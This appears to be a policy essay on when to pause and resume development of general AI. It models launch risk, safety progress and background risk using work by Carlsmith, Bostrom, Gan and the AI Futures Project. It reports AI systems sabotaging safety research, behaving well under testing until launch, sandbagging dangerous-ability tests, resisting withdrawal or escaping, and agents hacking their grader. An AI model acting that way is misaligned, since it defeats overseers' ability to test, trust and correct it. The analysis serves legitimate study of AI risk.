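Launch risk depends partly on what people do before the launch. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Extra time could therefore lower launch risk through technical research, better evaluation, or institutions that act on the results. It could also produce more capable researchers.

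Technical research depends on having suitable models to study. An earlier essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine of insight and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a year of research in 2027 would reduce the risk far more than a year in 2023, and one figure for yearly safety progress can't describe both. The research also takes computing power, which companies could otherwise sell to customers or use to build stronger models.

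Better tests and stronger regulators each do little to reduce AI risk without the other. Suppose a newly built system has a 20% chance of being one that would destroy humanity, and a test catches three-quarters of such systems. If a regulator blocks every system that fails, the chance that a dangerous one is launched falls from 20% to 5%. If developers ignore half of the failed tests, it falls only to 12.5%, and if they ignore all of them, it stays at 20%.

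The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found this weakness in a proposed US framework for frontier AI. The framework would require CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every new model on time. Staff and tools cost money, and delaying general AI would not provide them.

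Political institutions may also use time badly. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled. Governments can act much faster when they have the political will. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that the US government could already make companies slow down with little setup, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The preparation it recommends includes vetting auditors, agreeing on what they may see, and running small trials of the rules. Officials could do all of this while AI development continues, so only part of the benefit of preparation depends on delay.

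### Carlsmith's break-even rate

Carlsmith says safety progress has to reduce launch risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year for waiting to be worthwhile. He doesn't estimate the rate of progress directly, but he thinks this reduction is quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

The bottom of his range is his background risk of 0.1% a year. The top adds the 0.75% of people who die each year, whose deaths he assumes a safe superintelligence could prevent, making 0.85%, or roughly one percentage point. So the range mostly reflects a difference in values. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives needs AI risk to fall by about 0.1 percentage points for each year of delay, while someone who cares only about people now alive needs a fall about eight times as large, because both the background risk and the preventable deaths count.

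Both thresholds are slightly too strict because Carlsmith omits the basic model's factor of 1 − p. If the launch risk is 50%, it needs to fall by about 0.05 percentage points a year to offset the existential risk, and by about 0.4 points a year to offset both risks.

How long to wait depends heavily on the threshold. If launch risk starts at 30% and safety progress is 10% a year, the first year removes almost three percentage points of risk, well above the top of Carlsmith's range. Later years remove less, and waiting stops being worthwhile after about 13 years if both losses count, or about 34 years if only existential risk does. Similarly, Carlsmith writes in a note that the yearly reduction could drop below one point but stay above 0.1 points for a good while.

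Launch risk also can't fall below zero, so a risk of 1% can fall by 0.1 percentage points a year for at most ten years. Even if research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who put launch risk at 1% and background risk at 0.1% a year would gain almost nothing by waiting. Carlsmith criticizes advocates of restraint who would hold AI back at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling.

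His evidence that AI risk would fall fast enough is thin, as he more or less admits by calling it his "basic intuition". The intuition is that the easiest safety research comes first and that the threshold is low. The claim about research assumes that easy and useful research exists, which the most pessimistic researchers deny. The claim about the threshold is well supported, at least for people who accept his figure for background risk.

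### The AI Futures Project's numbers

The AI Futures Project gives much larger figures, though only "for the sake of example". The figures cover the same 18 months as Gan's scenario, from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the example, developing AI at full speed through this period brings a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

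A slowdown of about a year would then remove 35 percentage points of risk, compared with the one point McAleese expects from a year of research. The estimates differ partly because McAleese means an ordinary year of work by human researchers, while the AI Futures Project means a year in which AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. This is why the project wants most of the extra time to come late in the process.

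Research accounts for only part of the 35 points. Under the proposed rules, a company could also lower its assessed risk by using safer but less efficient designs, paying for closer monitoring, or withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. Waiting a year without those rules might reduce the risk much less.

The example's arithmetic also has a problem. The AI Futures Project suggests that a 40% total risk means an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. That comes to about 42% over 18 months, but if the rules add a year, the same monthly risk adds up to almost 60%. The average would have to be nearer 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%, and the group says it could be extremely hard for companies to keep the risk down to even 1%.

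### Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November 2026, turns these judgments into a full model. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a certain level and that AI development will never fall more than a year behind schedule. The year represents the lead over a rival country. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which it doesn't know when it has to set the rules.

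The model follows one AI laboratory through the AI Futures Project's 18 months. Its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, which makes the AI stronger, 45% serves customers, and 5% goes to safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers the danger of every later model:

hazard rate = (risk from running the current model + risk from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

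Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate. More computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Moving the whole laboratory to safety research gives that research 20 times the computing power but makes learning only 2.7 times faster.

Without any slowdown, three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. The hazard rate rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to a level that, if it held for a month, would give a 70% chance of catastrophe. Gan's ceiling is a hazard rate of about 4.9% a month for three companies together. At full speed, the laboratory would exceed that ceiling after 13 months.

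Gan works out how productive safety research must be from how much safety knowledge the final model needs. Without any such knowledge, the risk from just running the model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so reaching the ceiling requires almost six halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month limit.

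That calculation assumes the laboratory does only safety research, but it also has to build the AI, so Gan tests a policy in which it does both. For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops advancing its AI and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the original development schedule exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total, down from half, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety. It serves no customers until the 30 months are over.

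| Productivity of safety research (1 = Gan's assumed value) | Can the regulator keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Loss to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 2% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months first | 8% | 4.1% |

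Gan compares the 8% with the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The 75% is calculated with a research productivity of 1, so at a productivity of 0.69 the chance at full speed would be higher than 75%.

Doing the safety research first works well because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. In a related calculation, a 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later starting date does better. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful for stronger models, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once, so starting too early adds little risk.

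Losing early knowledge is a bigger threat to the two promises. If half of it is lost, doing the safety research first keeps both promises only if research is about 7% more productive than Gan assumes.

In this model, how people use a pause matters more than the pause itself. With a constant rate of learning, a well-timed 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the computing power it frees goes to safety research, but by only 12 points if all computing power goes to customers.

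Slowing down can increase the danger. If safety research has no effect, limiting capability research to gain a year's delay raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model. A strict monthly ceiling can also backfire. If research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and full speed still carries a 75% risk, obeying the ceiling takes 52 extra months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 points, because the added months outweigh the lower risk in each one.

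### What the model assumes

Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that makes a 12-month pause lower the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's example. That value, which he didn't measure, implies that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. The model can't show that a year of delay is useful, because it starts from that assumption. Gan also attributes the whole fall in risk to research during the pause, although the example includes other precautions that assessors would encourage.

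The 75% risk estimate is also disputed. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If a year's pause removes the same share of the risk at these lower levels, it cuts a 10% risk to about 4% and a 5% risk to about 2%. Either way, the risk falls by at least three points in a year, well above the top of Carlsmith's range. The case for a first year of delay can therefore hold at risks far below 75%, but only if safety research works about as well as the AI Futures Project supposes.

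The model covers only the loss of human control over AI, so its 8% excludes other risks to humanity, such as pandemics and wars unrelated to AI. This omission would be serious for a delay of decades, but it makes little difference for one year. Background risk of 0.1% a year would add about 0.1 percentage points, and even 2% a year would add only about two points, far less than the delay removes in the model.

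The same figures help explain a disagreement over how much an extra year or two can reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that reducing it that far would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. If Gan's calculation is extended to longer pauses at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level, the risk is 40% after one year, 18% after two, 8% after three and 3% after five. A year or two therefore reduces the risk greatly, as Amodei expects, but leaves it far from very small. No pause of this kind could bring the risk below about 2.7%, because the AI already in use poses some danger during the pause.

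Lifland aims for near-certain safety, which is more than the break-even condition requires. Cutting the risk from 8% to 3% takes two years, or about 2.5 percentage points a year, so it passes Carlsmith's test. After that, more waiting would remove at most a fraction of a point in this calculation, and requiring near-certainty could prolong the pause indefinitely.

### Who should do the research

Carlsmith wants AI systems to do most of the safety research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. He thinks relying on people alone would take a very long time if the problem is hard. AI systems could work faster, and developers could run many copies of them. This plan needs strong models and a lot of computing power, so it is incompatible with a ban on nearly all advanced AI.

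The AI doing the research may itself be misaligned. The AI Futures Project warns that sufficiently capable systems could sabotage the research and train the next model to serve their own goals. The company would then seem to make progress while launch risk stayed the same or rose. Weaker models are less able to do this, but they are probably also less useful as researchers. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that developers can build AIs that are both safe and effective as researchers, and considers this a better bet than the alternatives.

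Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. According to Carlsmith, they don't think people can solve the problem at the current level of human intelligence, so they would use a long ban to create researchers smarter than today's geniuses and have them work on it. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has supported some research into how AI models work inside. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a year of ordinary safety research lowers launch risk very little, and most of the benefit of waiting comes at the end.

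Carlsmith's main objection is the time this would take. Scientists would first have to discover how to enhance human intelligence biologically, then create the enhanced people, who would be few and would still think at the speed of a biological brain. He expects all this to take more than a decade. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves, as people fear AI will. And at some point they would probably have to experiment on real AI systems, with the same risks as before.

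Copying human brains into computers could avoid this slowness, since the copies could run fast and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far off, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in funding could make a big difference. AI could also speed up the work. He still expects automated safety researchers to arrive first, because copying brains requires slow biological experiments.

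A plan to enhance researchers may show no results for decades, so settling this dispute requires comparing the whole plan with the alternatives rather than applying the break-even condition. A pessimist might think that present methods will leave launch risk at 95%, but that enhanced researchers could lower it to 20% after a 30-year ban. On these estimates, with background risk at 0.1% a year, the ban raises humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 78%. With background risk at 1% a year, the ban still raises it to 59%.

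An optimist might expect automated research to bring launch risk down to 3% within five years. Launching at that point would give humanity a 96.5% chance of survival. A 30-year ban that brought launch risk down to 1% would give it about 96%, so the extra 25 years would not improve the odds. The optimist and the pessimist can agree about background risk and still disagree about the ban, because they disagree about whether present methods can work.

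The pessimist's plan also depends on the ban lasting. If it collapsed after ten years, before any enhanced researchers were ready, launch risk would still be 95% and humanity would have faced ten years of background risk with no benefit. Carlsmith doubts that a ban could hold for decades, partly because research on more efficient AI programs is hard to detect. Automated research would produce results sooner if it works, so some of the benefit would remain even if the ban collapsed after a few years.

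### What researchers can measure

Evaluation has improved, but researchers do not yet have a measured figure for safety progress. METR has published a Frontier Risk Report based on information from AI companies, but the AI Futures Project points out that the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

Modelers can say more about how much time a policy would gain than about how much risk that time would remove. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build stronger ones. Lifland's group estimates that applying this to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are uncertain, and nobody knows how much a given delay would reduce launch risk.

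Incidents give some evidence of how today's models behave. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. If such incidents became half as common over the next year, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that launch risk had halved.

A model can do well on a safety test without being safe. The AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose whether they have trained models to appear safer than they are, and it warns that companies might make models underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A safety method may also stop working on stronger models, as in Gan's case where half of the early knowledge is lost. Researchers could test for this by trying methods developed on one generation of models on the next. Repeated success would be evidence that safety knowledge lasts, though every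 model tested would still be too weak to take over.

The hardest limit to get around is that nobody can collect a record of failed launches of general AI, because the first failure could be an existential catastrophe. Engineers can learn how often aircraft fail from past flights, and US regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Estimates of AI launch risk, by contrast, will continue to depend on judgment, so two well-informed people can disagree about whether the same year of safety research removed ten percentage points of risk or none.

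## When to pause and when to resume

In the basic model, research removes the same fraction of the remaining launch risk every year. If this research goes faster at some stages of AI development than at others, the value of a pause can depend greatly on its timing, so planners have to choose when to start it as well as how long it should last.

### Bostrom's two phases

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a general AI that they could launch. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they release it widely. In Phase 1, safety researchers work with weaker systems, without knowing the design of the one that will matter most, so he expects moderate progress. In Phase 2, they can study the actual system, test it in confinement, adjust it, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety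 windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers use up the easiest ideas.

His scenarios split Phase 2 into four stages. Research removes the remaining launch risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. It removes 30% of the risk in the first 3.6 months and a total of 48% after 1.3 years. At the 5% rate, over the following five years it removes less than a quarter of what is left.

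The table gives some of Bostrom's results for scenarios in which safety progress is 5% a year in both Phase 1 and the third stage of Phase 2. He counts years of life for people now living, discounts later years by 3% a year, values a year of life after a successful launch twice as much as a year before it, and assumes mild risk aversion. In the last column, developers can also shorten Phase 1 or skip it.

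| General AI ready in | Launch risk today | Best pause after that | Best launch date if developers can get there sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months from today |
| 5 years | 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years from today |
| 5 years | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years from today |
| 5 years | 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years from today |
| 10 years | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years from today |
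| 10 years | 80% | 1.3 years | 7.2 years from today |

Many of the best pauses last 3.6 months or 1.3 years because research slows down at those points. Waiting another month is easily worthwhile while research is fast, but often stops being worthwhile once research slows to 5% a year.

### Hurrying in order to pause

In Bostrom's model, if launch risk is 50% today and general AI is five years away, the normal route takes 6.3 years, including a 1.3-year pause, and ends with a launch risk of 20%. If developers could have general AI at once, they would still pause for 1.3 years, but they would launch at a risk of 26%. They would lose the slow progress of Phase 1 but still get the whole windfall. In the model, launching five years sooner is worth the six extra points of risk, partly because about 12% of people now alive would otherwise die in those five years. If launch risk starts at 80%, even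 slow progress removes a lot of risk, so developers who are five years from general AI have no reason to hurry.

This is the reasoning behind the policy of "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, because it depends on technical difficulty and fierce competition. He thinks people may have more control over the length of the pause, and that a small change in it probably matters more than an equal change in the length of Phase 1.

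Bostrom's short pauses depend on which losses he counts. If the only goal is humanity's survival, the advice to hurry no longer holds. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, skipping Phase 1 in the same example lowers the chance of survival from 79% to 74%. The best pause also becomes far longer, about 66 years, because even progress of 2% a year reduces launch risk by more than the background risk adds, until launch risk falls below 5%.

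Reaching general AI early can still improve the odds of survival if something else fixes the launch date. Suppose humanity must launch in five years because another dangerous technology will arrive then. If developers take all five years to build the system, they have no time to pause, and launch risk is 39%. If they finish in 3.7 years and pause for the remaining 1.3, the risk is 22%. So people have a good reason to hurry through Phase 1 only if they can't launch later.

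### The trouble with pausing late

The windfall from studying a finished general AI is an assumption, since nobody has studied one. Amodei's view that current models are far more useful to study than those of 2023 is consistent with it. In Gan's model, a somewhat later pause does better if research becomes more productive as models improve.

In the five-year example, though, saving time for Phase 2 would be worthwhile even if the windfall were much smaller than Bostrom supposes. The last 1.3 years of Phase 1 would remove about 6.5% of the remaining risk, so research in the same amount of time in Phase 2 only has to remove more than that, and Bostrom assumes it removes 48%. A harder problem is that the two kinds of research may depend on each other. If researchers need years to develop ways of seeing inside AI models and general AI arrives first, they will have fewer methods to apply to it,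 so cutting Phase 1 short could shrink the windfall.

A system may also be dangerous before anyone launches it. During the pause, developers run it on their own computers and perhaps rely on it for safety research, so it could escape or sabotage their work. In the example where 20% launch risk remains after 1.3 years of pausing, pausing another year lowers humanity's chance of survival if the waiting itself carries a risk above 1.3% a year. In that case, someone who cares only about survival should pause no longer than Bostrom recommends. But the same danger is a reason to pause earlier, while the system is weaker and easier to contain. Gan points out that if a regulator has promised to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling, a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach.

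By the time general AI is ready, weaker systems may already have spread dangerous abilities, and a pause at the end of Phase 1 would come too late to prevent that.

The plan could also fail because developers never stop. A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper calls it "the Tokyo Drift strategy" because it means accelerating toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. In the example with a 50% launch risk, developers who skip Phase 1 and then refuse to pause face the full 50% when they launch. If they had gone through Phase 1, the risk would have been 39% even without a pause. Competition already pushes companies to develop AI quickly, and it makes pausing before launch harder. The plan is reasonable only if something will make developers pause when the time comes, and they should arrange that before they speed up.

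Carlsmith would apply restraint at each new level of capability and give developers a realistic way to earn permission for the next one. He thinks it may be misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve the problem and the race then resumes as before. Restraint at each level can stop a dangerous system well before general AI, and nobody has to guess in advance which stage will be most useful for research.

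The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes a similar approach called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer delays deployment or further development until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. Whether to pause therefore depends on the model's abilities and safeguards rather than on a date. This works only if developers test for a dangerous ability before it does harm, so they should set the trigger somewhat below the level they fear.

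### Launching when the tests allow it

A fixed pause lasts equally long whether researchers find the system harmless or very dangerous, so Bostrom adds safety tests to his two-phase model. The decision-maker doesn't know the new system's initial launch risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Research lowers that risk on the same schedule as before.

Developers run a test each time research cuts the risk by another 20% of its level. The probability that the system fails equals its current launch risk, so a system with a 90% risk fails nine times out of ten. After each result, the decision-maker revises the probabilities of the seven levels and decides whether to launch or wait.

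If general AI is ready today, the average launch risk is 50%. The first test comes after about ten weeks, when research has lowered that average to 40%. Passing lowers the estimate to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. One test can change the estimate more than a year of research does, though it doesn't change the system itself.

If third-stage progress is 5% a year, the best fixed pause without tests is 3.9 years. With tests, the average pause is about five years, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. The pause averages 1.4 years for systems whose launch risk started at 1%, and 8.9 years for those that started at 99%. If third-stage progress is 10% a year, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves the expected outcome on Bostrom's measure in both cases, because it lets people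 launch safe systems sooner and hold dangerous ones longer.

The improvement is small, at most 3.6% in any of Bostrom's eight scenarios. He attributes this partly to the tests being few and crude. They can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He adds that real tests could show researchers what to work on next.

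In another respect, his tests are unrealistically reliable. They assume that a dangerous system can't hide its danger, but a capable AI might notice the testing and behave well until launch. If systems fail only half as often as they should, the first pass lowers the estimated risk from 40% to 34% instead of 24%. If dangerous systems could always pass, passing would be no evidence of safety, however often the test was repeated.

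### Keeping the choice open

People who delay launching a superintelligence can usually change their minds, but they can't undo the launch if the system escapes human control. Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

Suppose the risk from launching a new system is equally likely to be 2% or 60%, and a year of testing will show which. If it is 60%, researchers can lower it to 20% within ten years. Suppose also that background risk is 1% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is 69% if the system is launched today, and 81% if it is launched in ten years whatever the tests show. If people test for a year, then launch if the risk is 2% and otherwise wait until year ten, the chance is 85%, four points higher than always waiting because the launch date depends on the test result.

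The break-even condition counts only the fall in launch risk, so it leaves out this benefit. A year in which research makes no system safer can still be worth its background risk if it shows which systems are safe. But this information is useful only if it can change the decision. If people would launch even after a bad result, or keep waiting even after a good one, the year of testing has no option value.

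*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models general AI as an asset of uncertain value that two rival countries can launch now or later. In its model, time spent on safety research raises the chance that the AI is aligned, whereas the usual models of such options treat safety testing as a fixed cost. An immediate launch in this model is almost certain to fail. The paper leaves the best launch date and the price of the option to future research. It also assumes that waiting leads to learning, so it can't show that people would learn fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

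The ability to pause has option value, as does the ability to launch. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", meaning that people should start creating ways to restrain AI now, so that they can use them if stronger evidence shows that they must. Someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake can still support this, because without brakes, delaying a launch may not be possible when the evidence arrives.

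Some launches are also easier to reverse than others. Developers can give a system to a few users, watch what happens and withdraw it, which preserves most of their ability to wait. This stops working once the system can resist withdrawal or copy itself elsewhere, and developers may not know when that happens.

Waiting can have irreversible consequences too. During a pause, a pandemic could end humanity, people will die of old age, and dangerous knowledge could spread, which a later launch couldn't undo. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or chips might accumulate and make a later restart more abrupt. Bostrom also warns that people who pause too early may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

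If a careful developer waits, a careless one may launch first. Suppose a leading company could launch at a 30% risk, and each year it waits there is a 10% chance that a rival launches first at a 60% risk. Waiting then adds three percentage points of risk a year, far more than a background risk of 0.1% does. The company should wait only if its own research removes more than about three points a year. Since a launch can't be undone, developers have reason to demand more evidence before launching, but waiting isn't automatically better, because it can also close off choices.

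### Three rules for resuming

Whoever starts a pause needs a rule for ending it. The rule could set a date, require launch risk to fall to a fixed level, or follow the break-even condition. In the next table, launch risk starts at 10%, background risk is 0.1% a year, and the figures in brackets show the length of the wait.

| Safety progress, per year | Survival if humanity launches after 23 years | Survival if it launches when risk reaches 0.1% | Survival if it launches at the break-even point |
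|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97.7% | 98.8% (12 years) | 98.8% (9 years) |
| 10% | 96.7% | 95.4% (46 years) | 96.7% (23 years) |
| 2.5% | 92.2% | 83.1% (184 years) | 92.5% (38 years) |
| 1% | 90.0% | 63.0% (461 years) | 90.05% (9.5 years) |

Gan observes that some rules for pacing AI fix the development dates and let the risk vary, while a risk ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. The same is true of rules for resuming. If research disappoints, a fixed date leads to a riskier launch, while a fixed safety standard leads to a longer wait. That longer wait is why the standard does so badly in the last two rows.

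The fixed date does surprisingly well here, but only because 23 years suits a background risk of 0.1%. If background risk were 0.5% and safety progress 10%, the same date would give humanity an 88% chance, less than the 90% it would have by launching immediately. But everyone can see whether a fixed date has passed, and it makes endless postponement harder.

Bostrom worries that the launch of general AI could be postponed again and again. People often put off something unpleasant when the moment comes, and they may do the same on every new launch date. This could also happen without any weakness of will if the people in charge were always replaced before they became very old or very sick, because each group would prefer to wait. He thinks that competition would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion might postpone forever.

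Another reader of his paper fears that the model itself would cause this, because if the recommended wait is three years today, it will still be three years next year. But if research goes as expected, launch risk will be lower next year and the remaining wait will be two years. The reader's fear would come true if people kept expecting progress that never came. To avoid this, they have to lower their estimate of safety progress when research falls short.

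A fixed safety standard can be very strict. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* counts halting certain kinds of work "until strong confidence in its safety is possible" as one form of slowing down. Carlsmith notes that some advocates of restraint ask for a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. He objects that background risk accumulates while people try to meet such a standard, so the decision to resume should depend on how much risk further delay would add and how much it would remove. In the table's second row, reaching a launch risk of one in a million would take 115 years. Humanity would have an 89% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, slightly lower than if it had launched on the first day.

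The best argument for strict standards is that the estimates may be wrong. Suppose assessors in the same case put launch risk at a fifth of its true level, so they think it starts at 10% when it really starts at 50%. They launch after 23 years, when they estimate the risk at 1% but it is really 5%, and humanity's overall chance is 92.9%. If the rule had required an estimate of 0.2%, they would have launched after 39 years, and the chance would have been 95.2%. If their estimates had been right, the stricter rule would have lowered the chance by only 0.8 points. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-four chance that the estimates are five times too low, and little chance that they are too high.

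This margin is needed because risk estimates are likely to be too low on average. Companies want to launch, AI systems may behave better in tests than afterward, and if several companies make their own estimates, the most optimistic one will launch first. Uncertainty alone wouldn't justify a margin, since assessors could use their average estimate.

Gan's model has a different kind of margin. He counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at the lowest research productivity the regulator can't rule out. He cites work by Koh and Sanguanmoo showing that when people don't know how they will learn about a technology's dangers, a speed limit that adapts to what they learn gives the best worst-case guarantee.

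These arguments don't justify a standard that nobody can meet. The margin against a fivefold error adds 16 years in the example, but requiring proof might add centuries. If safety progress is slow or background risk is high, even a moderate margin can do more harm than good.

The break-even rule has the opposite weakness. It gives the best results in the table because the table, like the basic model, assumes every number is known. Bostrom says that safety standards in general might be better in theory than an outright ban but hard to specify precisely. A company could also dispute every estimate until the rule allowed what the company wanted. A regulator would do better to use the break-even condition to choose a specific risk level, add a margin for bias, and revise both on fixed dates.

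Despite his objection, Carlsmith thinks AI companies that could endanger everyone should have to justify their safety in at least as much detail as is required for nuclear plants and airliners. He thinks it should be illegal for them to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear standards. But he would let those standards change if projects outside the agreement were catching up.

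## Protection without general AI during a delay

The third premise of the case for building general AI now was that nothing less would reduce the other existential risks as much. Even if that is true, general AI may not be urgent, because weaker defenses only have to hold those risks down while researchers make its launch safer. McAleese notes that reducing the other existential risks might let humanity safely delay superintelligence if safety research needed more time.

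### A longer safe wait

Suppose background risk is 0.5% a year and launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year as safety work progresses. In the basic model, the best wait is about 7 years. If vaccines, treaties and other measures halve background risk to 0.25% a year, the best wait is about 14 years, and humanity's best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe rises from 91.8% to 94.2%. Most of that gain comes from the protection, because launching after 7 years with these measures in place would give a 93.5% chance. The longer wait adds the rest.

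As long as background risk is small compared with safety progress, each halving of it lengthens the best wait by about

(ln 2) / r

which is the time research takes to halve launch risk. That is about 7 years at 10% safety progress and almost 28 years at 2.5%.

Humanity would still need general AI eventually if nothing else could remove the remaining risk. A risk of 0.25% a year would add up to a 22% chance of catastrophe over a century without general AI.

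Real defenses take time to build and may stop working, so the next table varies both dates.

| Protection that halves a background risk of 0.5% a year | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 91.8% |
| Starts today | 14 years | 94.2% |
| Starts in 5 years | 14 years | 93.0% |
| Starts in 10 years | 14 years | 91.9% |
| Starts today, fails after 10 years | 10 years | 93.9% |

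Protection that takes ten years to arrive is almost worthless here, because humanity could have launched general AI after seven years with nearly the same odds. If the protection takes much longer than ten years, humanity should launch without waiting for it. If people can foresee that a defense will fail in year 10, they should launch then, before the danger returns.

### Differential technological development

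In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He called for "differential technological development", delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

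Bostrom also put superintelligence on his list of technologies to speed up, because it could reduce many risks at once. He wrote that its own dangers were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". But the better the vaccines and sensors on his list work, the less humanity gains from having superintelligence early.

McAleese uses the idea to argue for delay. If governments slowed synthetic biology and nanotechnology along with AI, they could postpone superintelligence without exposing humanity to those other technologies first. He admits that this much coordination may be hard to achieve.

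*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into the study of how governments and funders steer innovation, using low-emission technology as its example. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on that paper, states the principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." It describes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as when a DNA synthesizer is built not to make certain sequences. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes make the dangerous technology unnecessary.

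Sandberg prefers speeding up helpful technologies because bans have a mixed record. In his examples, bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail on technologies that people can develop cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. DNA synthesis is becoming one of these as benchtop machines spread, so controls on it may be useful now but weaker in ten years, as in the last row of the table.

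Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a political condition in *d/acc* (2025). He wants defenses that don't depend on giving more power to a central authority, since the authority may itself become the danger. That rules out the camera necklaces in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world. AI safety researchers raised the objection Buterin found most compelling, which is that if general AI is only three years away, there is no time to build all these defenses, so people also have to slow AI down. On that view people need both, because a delay gives them time to build the defenses that make the delay less dangerous.

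### How much biological defense could do

Engineered pandemics are the largest background risk that people can already plan for. On Ord's figures, eliminating that risk would lower total background risk from about 0.09% to 0.056% a year and lengthen the best wait in the standard case from 24 years to 29. Halving pandemic risk would add about two years. Biological defenses alone can therefore double the wait, as in the first example, only if background risk is much higher than Ord estimates and pandemics make up most of it.

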